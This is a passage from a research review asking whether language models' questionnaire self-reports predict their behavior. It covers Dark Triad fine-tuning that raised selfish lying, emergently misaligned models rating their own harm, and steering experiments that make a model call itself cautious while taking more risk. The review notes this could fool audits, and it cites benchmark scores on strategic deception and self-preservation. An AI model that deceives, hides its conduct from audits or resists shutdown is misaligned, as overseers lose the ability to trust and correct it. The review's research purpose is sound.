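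The other four measures are also self-reports. One covers how likely the respondent would be to donate to nine kinds of cause, such as animal welfare or the arts, and its pattern correlated 0.45 with the human pattern. The remaining three cover helping others (0.39), everyday actions over the past year (0.73) and the Big Five (0.64). The model has no everyday actions to report, so the high correlation on that measure shows that it can answer as a person with the induced trait would.

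Yehudai and colleagues also tried replacing the description of a value with a completed values questionnaire. The average match with the human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17, but GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the questionnaire (0.68) as with the description (0.66). Some models can therefore work out a character from questionnaire answers and keep to it in other tests. Kocielnik and colleagues found similar priming when models could see their own earlier answers, whereas Yehudai and colleagues supplied the answers.

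### Training models on dark personality items

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of honesty in people and models. The Dark Triad is three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation of others), narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance) and psychopathy (a lack of feeling for others). The researchers gave 318 people a 27-item questionnaire for these traits, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas, risk games and a sender-receiver game. In three rounds of the sender-receiver game, lying earned the sender more at the receiver's expense. In three others, telling the truth helped the receiver and cost the sender little or nothing.

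They then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on other questionnaires for the same traits. Each training example paired an item with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever showed more of the trait. The Machiavellian version needed only 36 examples, the narcissistic one 40 and the psychopathic one up to 64. A fourth version trained on all of them. Each model took the tests five times, and the averages were as follows:

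| | Before training | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Selfish lies (of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Helpful truths (of 3) | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |
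| Accepts unjustified harm | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% | 72% |

Self-reports and behavior both moved in the antisocial direction in every version. The narcissistic models lied in 54% of the rounds where lying was advantageous, up from 34%. Given the spread of the scores, this difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41 between receiving the training and lying. In people, the correlation between honesty-humility and cheating is about 0.18. The models' correlation should be larger than the human one because, as with λ, it compares an extreme with a baseline.

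The 27-item questionnaire shares no items with the training data, so the models learned more than to repeat answers. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on the opposite answers, the models' average Dark Triad score fell to 1.89. Since the direction of the change in self-reports depended on the answers used in training, the mere fact of being trained can't explain it.

The lying results are less secure, because some of the extra lies could be random answers. A model that answered at random would tell 1.5 selfish lies and 1.5 helpful truths, and all four versions moved closer to 1.5 on both measures. Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions. Random answers can't explain the other results, though, because they would give questionnaire scores of 3 and 50% acceptance of harm for a greater good, and the trained models scored well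 above both.

#### How closely do the models match people?

The traits are much less distinct in the models. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. Training on narcissism items raised psychopathy scores by 1.20 points and narcissism scores by only 1.04. The numbers of selfish lies also differed by no more than 0.19 between versions, about what we would expect by chance from 35 runs of each. The training seems to have induced a generally unpleasant character instead of three separate traits.

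Lulla and colleagues emphasize that narcissism was associated with lying in both people and models, but the link in people was weak. They predicted each trait from all the other measures, using a method that discards predictors that add little. Lying had a coefficient of only 0.09 for predicting narcissism. The full set of measures predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average when tested on people left out of the calculation.

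People's and models' responses to the dilemmas also don't match very closely. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more willing to cause harm for a greater good, but their willingness to cause unjustified harm added almost nothing to the prediction of their scores. In the Machiavellian models, acceptance of unjustified harm rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 points for harm that served a greater good. These models became less concerned about harm in general rather than more calculating about it.

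No behavioral task helped predict people's psychopathy scores, but the psychopathic models lied more and accepted more harm. This mismatch is harder to interpret because the human analysis also included empathy scores. A task that overlapped with empathy scores might add nothing to the prediction, even if it correlated with psychopathy by itself.

Some of the change in behavior may also come directly from the training examples. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree with "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. The narcissism items are better evidence of generalization, because hardly any of them concern lying. But the training examples for all versions included a system prompt telling the model to emulate behavior associated with specific traits. The models were therefore instructed to carry the character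 over to new situations, and the results don't show how training on the 36 items would have changed their behavior without that instruction.

### Models that describe their own training

Lulla and colleagues trained the self-report and observed the behavior. Betley and colleagues did the reverse in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without describing it, and the models could then describe what they had learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that can state "The code I write is insecure" after training on such code.

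*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model can correctly describe a behavior it was trained on even when the training changed only a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on to a model's weights that researchers use. It also reports that this ability is specific to a domain, so learning to describe one trained behavior does not give a model accurate knowledge of its behavior in general.

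*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports also change when researchers reverse the behavior. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code.

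To measure harm, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for a joke about disabled people. The models also rated themselves as harmless or harmful in several formats, with no examples of their behavior in view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for measured harm, and their self-ratings were close to zero. The edited models averaged:

| Training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
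|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, including the three originals, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is far higher than any correlation Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings in unedited models. A general idea of how AI assistants behave can't fully explain the correlation, because that idea would lead a model to call itself harmless.

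But the self-ratings tracked harm less well after retraining. Models retrained on correct trivia were slightly more harmful than models trained on insecure code (0.43 against 0.39), yet they rated themselves much less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). Retraining removed most of the self-reported harm but less than half of the actual harm caused by the wrong answers, so the self-ratings made the retraining look as if it had nearly worked. The problem was mainly in the two smaller models, since retraining reduced measured harm in the largest one to 0.18.

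Part of the discrepancy may come from how Vaugrante and colleagues scored harm. They generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the worst. A model that replied harmfully 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in ten, but could still fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. An average over all ten replies would have been more comparable to the model's self-rating.

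The 15 versions also come from only three models of one family, and most of the differences between them come from the training. The correlation shows that a large, deliberate change in behavior usually appears in the model's self-report. It doesn't show that a model would notice a small change, or that a model with an incentive to hide its behavior would report it, as the researchers point out. They also didn't ask the models to rate other AI systems. A model that had become hostile might call every AI harmful, which would make its self-rating accurate without any specific knowledge of itself.

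### Why do some personas have no effect?

Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona changed the model's self-report but barely changed its sycophancy. One possible explanation is that they used a prompt, while Lulla and Vaugrante changed the model's weights. The rest of the conversation, including the task instructions, can weaken a prompt's effect, whereas training changes the model itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sakai, Yeh and their colleagues also used prompts and found large effects on behavior in games.

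The size of the change matters too. The agreeable persona strengthened a tendency the models already had, whereas Lulla and colleagues moved theirs in the direction that safety training discourages. The Machiavellian versions scored about five standard deviations above the untrained models on Machiavellianism. A link between trait and behavior that is too weak to detect across ordinary runs could produce a clear effect across a difference that large.

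Most of the positive results also come from tasks whose wording resembles the trait, unlike the tasks that Han and colleagues used. A model needs little interpretation to get from "never take advantage of others" to an even split of $100, or from agreeing that cheating is fine to choosing a lie that pays. Lulla and colleagues did not test models on the balloon task or the other risk games, because those games depend on feedback over many rounds. Their results so far provide no evidence about the kind of task in which personas have had least effect.

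Role-play could account for nearly all of the prompted results. A model given a description of a selfish person can answer the questionnaire and play the game as that person would, so both measures change. For someone who wants a chatbot to stay in character, that may be all that matters. But it shows that the model has learned how traits and choices go together in people, which doesn't tell us how the model behaves when it isn't playing a character. Training can also produce a character that the model then plays on every test, so a change in both measures after fine-tuning doesn't prove introspection either.

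### What follows for models that nobody has edited?

Steering can shift questionnaire scores and behavior together in every model even when the original scores are misleading about which models cooperate more. Suppose Model A scores 2 on agreeableness and cooperates 60% of the time, while Model B scores 3 and cooperates 40% of the time. Steering raises each model's score by one point and its cooperation by 30 percentage points. Model B still scores higher than Model A and cooperates less. A score of 3 could mean 40% cooperation (B before steering) or 90% (A after steering), so a buyer couldn't use the score alone to predict how often a model will cooperate.

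Unedited models differ enough in cooperation and trust for a good questionnaire to have something to predict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference between the least and most cooperative models. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, which is near the middle of the models' range. Scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

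The induction studies provide little evidence on whether questionnaires capture these differences. Sakai and colleagues measured Big Five scores before changing any traits, but in only three models. Lulla and colleagues had seven unedited models, which is also too few, and analyzed them mainly as a baseline for the trained ones.

More direct tests on unedited models have been discouraging. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' predictions about themselves fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior. When the models had seen the exact questions, their predictions correlated 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so the predictions contained almost nothing specific to the model making them. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained were very different from a typical assistant, which may be why their self-reports were more informative.

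Stated preferences can also fail to predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated from models' answers how much weight they gave their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, when there were no future rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from what the models did, most consistently for the models' own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

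## Do self-reports and behavior depend on the same directions inside the model?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can test whether self-report and behavior have a common source by making the same change to the model's internal activations during the questionnaire and during the task, then checking whether its answers, its behavior, or both change. Prompts that induce a trait can't show this, because a model playing a character can work out separately how the character would answer and how it would act.

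### How a steering vector works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector for risk-taking, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as descriptions of risk-takers and descriptions of cautious people. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other.

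Suppose we use only two of the numbers, and they average 2.5 and 1 after the risk-taking text and 1 and 3 after the cautious text. The difference is (1.5, −2), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). Adding a multiple of this direction while the model works on something else should shift its output the way the risk-taking text would, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

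A model may treat the same prompt as an instruction when it plays a game and as a character sketch when it answers a questionnaire. A vector avoids this problem because it adds no text to the context. Researchers can also keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which avoids the priming that made models' answers match their behavior in the June 2026 prompting study.

The same vector still pushes a model from a different starting point in self-reports than in behavior, because asking for a self-report shifts the model's activations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured directions for four states, including impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate its own state moved its activations along these directions by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A neutral question about the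 length of the last reply moved them just as far.

### Nine ways to build a risk-taking vector

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to study risk-taking in four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured behavior with the card task and a balloon task in which the model chooses the number of pumps in advance. They scored each task as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model chose more than half the maximum and the probability that it chose half or less.

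The self-report measures were DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory. The Big Five risk score adds openness and extraversion and subtracts the other three traits, because people who take more risks tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the rest.

Seven of the nine methods start from text, and the other two use the model's own choices. In one of those two, the researchers showed the model 32 card-task boards with different numbers of loss cards and different payoffs, and calculated how many cards it would turn on each. They then took the model's average activations on the 16 boards where it would turn the most cards and subtracted its average activations on the other 16.

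An effect is the difference between a score with the vector added and the same score with it subtracted. Any push changes the answers a little, so the researchers also tried eight random vectors per model and divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random ones. An effect passed this control if it exceeded about 3.5 of these units in the intended direction. The median effects were:

| Source of the vector | Example of risk-seeking text | Behavior | Self-report |
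|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices (2) | None | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers (3) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions (2) | "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable, and assertive" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions of people give 40 combinations of method, model and task. None passed the control for behavior, but 31 passed on the questionnaires. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 combinations for behavior but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-report. Only task instructions regularly changed both, passing in 11 of 16 combinations for behavior and 24 of 32 for self-report. The figure of 33.4 is the least reliable because the random vectors were a poor basis for comparison on DOSPERT.

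Some of the self-report effects are unsurprising, since a vector made from "extremely outgoing" should raise agreement with "is talkative". But the vectors made from Big Five descriptions, which never mention risk, moved DOSPERT scores by 8.8 units, about as much as they moved Big Five Inventory scores. When the researchers removed from the risk-taker vectors everything they shared with the Big Five and task-instruction vectors, only 7% of their effect on self-reports remained. Self-reports about risk and personality therefore seem to depend on overlapping directions, much as people's answers about the two are correlated. The overlap is not universal, because two of the description-based vectors barely raised DOSPERT scores in Qwen and OLMo, or even lowered them.

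Even at up to eight times the usual steering strength, the vectors made from the descriptions had little effect on behavior, averaging 1.3 units or less. But these vectors are much weaker than the text they came from. At the highest strength, the thrill-seeking vector had only 21% of the effect on self-report that the same text had as a system prompt, and 7% of the effect on behavior. As prompts, the descriptions did push behavior toward risk, although self-report typically moved almost six times as far. The result of 0 out of 40 therefore doesn't mean that describing a risk-taker has no effect on how a model plays.

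### Risk, or just a large number?

The instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" combines taking risks with choosing a large number. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for surface features. One was the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few" in place of "many". Neither sentence mentions risk, yet this vector had a larger effect on the card task than the vector for the full risk instruction (2.9 versus 1.9 in log-odds).

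They then removed the surface features from each risk vector. If v is the vector and q is an unwanted direction of length 1, the cleaned vector is v − (v·q)q. Removing the direction (1, 0) from (0.6, −0.8), for example, leaves (0, −0.8).

After this, the task-instruction vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report but only 32% of their effect on behavior, and that remainder did not pass the control at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices, which no instruction had shaped, kept 74% of their effect on behavior.

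The researchers conclude that task instructions affect behavior mostly through their wording. They also argue that any surface cue they missed would make the remaining effect look too large, so the true gap may be wider. But they may have removed too much. Players take risks in this game by turning many cards, so a direction for "many cards" probably includes part of the risk-taking the researchers wanted to keep. A game in which the riskier choice was the smaller number would settle this.

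### Separate directions, partly shared processing

The vectors that changed behavior were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-reports, meaning their cosine similarity was close to 0. The absolute value of cosine similarity was on average 0.41 higher between vectors that changed the same measure than between vectors that changed different ones.

Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.01, so any two directions with no particular reason to align should have a similarity near zero. Orthogonal vectors can also promote the same tendency. The vectors from task instructions and from the model's own choices were also largely separate from each other, although both made models turn more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier search that found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that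 all made a model write code.

Removal tests provide better evidence because they show whether an effect depends on what two vectors share. The researchers took the vectors that change behavior and removed everything they shared with the self-report vectors. The vectors from task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behavior, and those from the model's own choices kept 92%, so the small overlap contributed little to either effect.

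A more drastic test removes a set of directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, so that no later step can use them. Removing the own-choice directions left the task-instruction vectors with only 29% of their effect on self-report, a dependence that the first test had missed. This result is hard to explain if self-report and behavior use entirely separate mechanisms.

The shared directions may have nothing to do with risk, however. Both the questionnaires and the tasks ask for a number, and models may need some of the 12 surface directions to turn any internal tendency into a numerical answer. Removing those 12 directions from the model stopped steering from changing self-reports, while removing 12 random directions barely reduced its effect.

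### Moving report and conduct apart

If a single direction controlled both self-report and behavior, mixing it with its reverse could weaken, cancel or flip both effects, but could not push self-report and behavior in opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by combining a behavior vector B with a self-report vector S. They used (1 − β)B + βS to push both toward risk and (1 − β)B − βS to push them in opposite directions, varying β from 0.3 to 0.7.

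The first combination moved self-report and behavior in the same direction in 91% of cases. The second moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen. In about half of those cases, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risk. These figures exclude DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, where the self-report vectors hadn't worked by themselves. Including those results lowers the 77% to about 70%.

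When β was raised from 0.3 to 0.7, self-report and behavior moved in opposite directions more often (87%, up from 66%), but the effect on the card task fell from 42.4 units to 8.8. Some behavior vectors also moved self-report slightly in the same direction as behavior, and each additional unit of that movement lowered the rate of opposite movement by 3.8 percentage points.

Self-reports and behavior are linked, but too weakly to protect an audit from manipulation. Someone who controls a model's weights could make its behavior riskier while making its questionnaire answers more cautious. Steering experiments can't show how often ordinary training produces this mismatch.

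### Is risk-taking a single trait in behavior?

The vectors built from models' own choices had the largest effects on behavior, but they kept only 7% of their effect on the other risk task. One vector built from balloon choices shifted choices by 1.63 in log-odds on the balloon task and by 0.03 on the card task. In people, too, different risk tasks correlate very weakly. If models have no general tendency to take risks in games, no questionnaire score for risk-taking could predict their behavior across games, even if the models answered honestly.

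But these vectors may represent how favorable a board looks rather than a taste for risk. A model would presumably turn more cards on a board with few loss cards or small penalties, so the difference between high-choice and low-choice boards may partly reflect those features. Similarly, a person who wrongly believed that a deck was safe would turn more cards without becoming more keen to skydive or pump balloons. This would explain why the vectors neither transfer nor change self-reports. Researchers would need to compare bold and cautious choices on the same board to rule it out.

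An earlier experiment, in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), found wider transfer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths had Gemma-2-9B choose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times, then fitted vectors to the preferences these choices revealed. Steering the model with these vectors changed its choices in four new gambles and its risk ratings of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping. Vectors made from lists of risk and safety words had little effect on the gambles, which agrees with the results for descriptions.

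This only partly contradicts the 7% figure. Rating bungee jumping as less dangerous is different from being more willing to do it, and choosing between gambles is closer to the original test than the balloon task is to the card task. Zhu and colleagues also picked the most effective layer for each measure. With their main method, this was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. They used a different vector at each layer, so the strongest results don't come from a single direction.

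Liu and colleagues found more similarity between kinds of risk. In Llama-3.1-8B, their vectors for financial, ethical, health, recreational and social risk had cosine similarities between 0.44 and 0.87, while the median absolute cosine similarity across all pairs of their 20 facets was 0.13. But they built these vectors from written reasons for taking or avoiding a risk. Reasons for skydiving and for buying a speculative stock may be similar even if the choices depend on different calculations.

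### Vectors from scenarios and fictional characters

The same vectors had large effects on choices, which seems to contradict the failure of trait descriptions in the card and balloon tasks. Liu and colleagues generated a rationale for each of the two options in many scenarios, averaged the difference in activations between the two rationales, and tested the resulting vector on new scenarios. Across seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, steering in one direction raised the share of less restrained choices from 21.3% to 82.7%, and steering in the other direction lowered it to 9.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors of the same size had little effect.

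The contradiction may come from the test. Each option in these scenarios includes a reason worded as a preference, such as "I'm drawn to...", and the vectors come from similar reasons. The model is therefore partly choosing a self-description when it picks an option, whereas in the card task it only gives a number. The researchers also selected the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Still, the effect wasn't limited to first-person statements. In scenarios where the model picked a way of working and then did the work, choice rates differed by 67.4 percentage points between the two steering directions. The questionnaire comparison covered only unsteered models, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would also have changed self-reports.

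Different vectors can also lead a model to the same choice with different explanations. Liu and colleagues built a second set of vectors from the described actions instead of the reasons, and the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. In the grocery scenario, both kinds of vector made Llama-3.1-8B leave everything in the bags, but it explained that it liked being flexible with the vector from reasons and that it wasn't "in the mood" to unpack with the vector from actions. In a scenario about sincerity, the vector from actions made the model's conduct contradict its report within a single reply, when it announced honest feedback and then told a professor "You're a genius".

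For the Big Five, the best evidence from a larger model comes from Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each trait score. The directions for different traits overlapped little. However, Bhandari and colleagues found Big Five steering directions that were not independent, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026).

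The directions detected traits well but were less effective for steering the model. They separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, although the regression had not used those adjectives. When the model had to choose the five of ten statements that fitted it best, the extraversion vector moved its choices from "I don't talk a lot" to "I am the life of the party". The same vector had no observable effect when the prompt included a character description. It also seemed to change little in open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer.

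This result fits the pattern for risk, and it comes from a model about nine times as large. But Frising and Balcells judged the open-ended answers by reading them, without a score that could detect a small change. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, which may not be enough to affect a long reply.

Martorell and Bianchi found directions that did change both self-ratings and replies. Steering changed self-ratings as intended in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. A judge model also recognized which of two steered replies showed more of the state, with a median accuracy of 82%, though a model that sounds impulsive in a reply may not make impulsive decisions. The self-ratings were imprecise, however. A rating was tied more closely to the direction for its own state than to any of the other three directions in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

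### How far do the risk results reach?

The main experiment covers only risk, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest open models. The result may not hold for other traits, such as cooperation. For example, the agreeableness vector that Ong and colleagues used greatly changed how a model played the prisoner's dilemma. The structure of behavior may also differ in larger models that use tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector for risk calibration mainly made the model act more autonomously, and that its effect on how the model handled risk was about a third as large.

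The measures of behavior are also limited. Kocielnik and colleagues inferred single decisions from the probabilities of possible answers, and in the balloon task only about 4% of the probability fell on plain numbers. The card task doesn't have this problem and gives the same overall result, but neither resembles a long task in which a model could repeatedly take or avoid risks.

The method also assumes that a trait lies along a straight line in activation space. If a model encodes risk-taking as a curve, or as a combination of several features, self-report and behavior could share a source that none of the nine methods would find. Training results give some reason to consider this possibility. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on risky decisions described themselves as risk-seeking, whereas vectors from models' own risky choices barely changed their self-reports. Training can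 alter many directions at once, so it may affect a link between self-report and behavior that a single vector misses, or it may create a new one.

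## Do behaviors correlate in the same pattern as questionnaire scores?

Models' scores on different questionnaires rise and fall together, and so do their scores on different tests of behavior. In each case, one dimension accounts for about half or more of the differences between models. The evidence doesn't show whether it is the same dimension, because it comes from separate studies of different sets of models. A limited search found no study that compares the two correlation matrices in the same models.

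### How questionnaire scores go together

Han and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction tuning. They used Big Five scores to predict scores for self-regulation, and compared the results with research on people:

| Trait | Before tuning | After tuning | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7.6 | 12.3 | Positive |
| Agreeableness | 6.6 | 11.4 | Positive |
| Openness | Not significant | 15.2 | Positive |
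| Extraversion | Not significant | 23.3 | Mixed |
| Neuroticism | Not significant | −16.3 | Negative |

These coefficients are too large to be standardized, so they are presumably in points on the self-regulation questionnaire. After tuning, every link is stronger and the signs fit the human pattern, although the strongest link is with extraversion, for which human findings are mixed.

The evidence for this change is weak. An equation with five predictors and a constant can fit any six points exactly, so six models alone can't establish the pattern, and the analysis depends on running each model 27 times. Tuning also reduced the variation in self-regulation scores by 45%, and less noise would strengthen the links even if nothing else changed. Finally, tuning pushes models to sound like a good assistant, which is open, friendly, disciplined and calm, so the models it changes most may move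 on all these traits together.

The pattern also seemed not to hold when Han and colleagues gave models a persona. An agreeable persona had no consistent effect on self-reported self-regulation, and they report that a self-regulated persona lowered agreeableness. Average agreeableness could still have stayed the same or risen, though, because their analysis predicted whether a run had the persona from all six trait scores at once. A negative coefficient for agreeableness means that, among runs with the same scores on the other traits, the less agreeable ones were more likely to have the persona.

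In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) covered many more traits by giving 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and coping with emotion. They combined each questionnaire's items into one score that captured the main way the models differed. They then found the principal components, which are weighted sums of these scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component, which led to their later 48-item questionnaire, accounted for 47.1% of the variation and the next for 12.0%. In random data of this size, the first would account for about 8%.

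Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with this component above 0.5 in absolute value. But the analysis used only one score per questionnaire, which leaves out anything else the questionnaire measures. The component's share would probably be smaller if the analysis included those other dimensions.

To find out what the component meant, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations (standardized coefficient 0.23), and less with socially desirable items (−0.41). All six properties together explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear. The component may partly reflect a habit of agreeing. Plisiecki and colleagues report that raw scores in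 the follow-up with that questionnaire correlated about 0.6 with the tendency to agree, as they had in the original data.

The follow-up also found that training changes how self-reports correlate. Claims of distress and warmth were linked in base models, but later training separated them. Among 67 models tested before and after that training, claims of warmth rose in 62, while claims of distress rose in some and fell in others. The two changes were uncorrelated (−0.03) after adjustment for the tendency to agree. The base models had to answer in a different format, which may explain part of the difference. Still, questionnaire correlations calculated from today's assistants may not hold for models trained differently.

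### Patterns that come from the words

A model could produce a human-like pattern of self-reports just by knowing which traits people think go together. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as wild and tame. Each pair appeared in a separate prompt, so a model couldn't see its earlier ratings. The commercial models' self-ratings closely followed the way traits go together in human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The open models' self-ratings were noisier and sometimes contradictory.

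Models have learned these patterns in detail. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared how 385 trait pairs relate to one another in human data and in a language model. The human and model matrices correlated at 0.71, even with comparisons between closely related traits excluded.

Some of the structure in questionnaire scores is in the wording of the items. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that looks for factors using only this wording. For a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, its five factors had an average Tucker's congruence of 0.74 with the factors in people's answers. Three matched fairly closely and two only weakly.

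We would therefore expect a human-like correlation matrix from a model that has learned what the items mean, whether or not its answers reflect its own behavior. A human-like behavioral matrix is harder to produce this way, because a model playing a card game or replying to a customer has no list of trait words to keep consistent.

### How behaviors go together

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the broadest behavioral matrix, covering 24 models and 37 safety-relevant behaviors, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. Its 904 scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, the model has criticized the finances of a user's business, and the user insists that the model is wrong, citing experience at a startup accelerator. The model does well if it maintains its criticism despite the user's claimed authority.

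Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the model did exactly what the scenario tests for) to 5 (exemplary). On 50 of the scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with average human scores.

Models that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, compared with 7.8% for the second and about 14% for the first component in random data. Strategic deception had the highest loading on the first component, at 0.96.

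Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores. That is too small to show whether models with better behavior overall do better or worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that better-behaved models show less self-preservation, but if 5 is a good score on this behavior too, it would mean that these models did slightly worse on it. The loading's small size does suggest that a model's general score poorly predicts how it will respond to a threat of shutdown or replacement.

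#### Is the general factor just capability?

More capable models may do better because they notice a trap or understand what the user needs. Petrova and Burden compared scores on the general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The correlation was 0.72 across the 19 models that had both scores, so capability could account for about half of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the share could be from a sixth to more than three-quarters.

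Even if capability correlated 0.72 with the general factor, it wouldn't explain all the correlations between behaviors. If capability affected behavior only through that factor, two behaviors that correlate 0.54 overall would still correlate about 0.36 among equally capable models.

Behaviors may also correlate because companies train for many of them at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. The five highest-scoring models in their study all came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the three lowest came from Mistral. The 24 models came from only nine companies, so the study has fewer than 24 independent cases.

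Using one judge for all 37 behaviors may also raise the correlations. If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gives higher scores to a certain tone, a model that writes in that tone could gain points on every behavior. The human ratings make a large distortion less likely, but they covered only 50 conversations.

The size of the general factor also depends on which behaviors researchers include. Developers want their models to do well on all 37 of these. A set that included risk-taking in games, where there is no obvious right answer, might show a much weaker general factor. For example, the risk-taking vectors that strongly changed choices in one game had almost no effect in another. An analysis of edited models also found three behavioral factors instead of one.

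### Two dominant factors can be unrelated

The factor that accounts for most of the variation in one set of measures may be unrelated to the main factor in another set. For example, height, arm length and shoe size share one strong factor, and income, savings and house value share another. The strength of these two factors doesn't show whether taller people tend to be richer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies, and they differ far more in how they describe themselves than in how they behaved. In the 50-model questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues, scores on the first component ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. Flash scored 5.5 and Pro −7.5, a difference of about 70% of the range. In Petrova and Burden's tests, their average behavior scores were 3.59 and 3.66, a difference of 4% of the range. One pair of models can't settle whether the questionnaire and behavior factors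 match, but this pair shows how different they could be.

The two factors could also correlate without measuring the same trait. In the follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues, among post-trained models, larger ones made fewer claims of distress (a correlation of −0.42 with size). If size were a perfect stand-in for capability, and capability were the only connection, claims of distress would correlate about −0.30 with the general behavior factor (−0.42 × 0.72). A researcher could easily mistake this correlation for evidence that calm models behave better, even though model size would explain it.

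### What predictive validity guarantees

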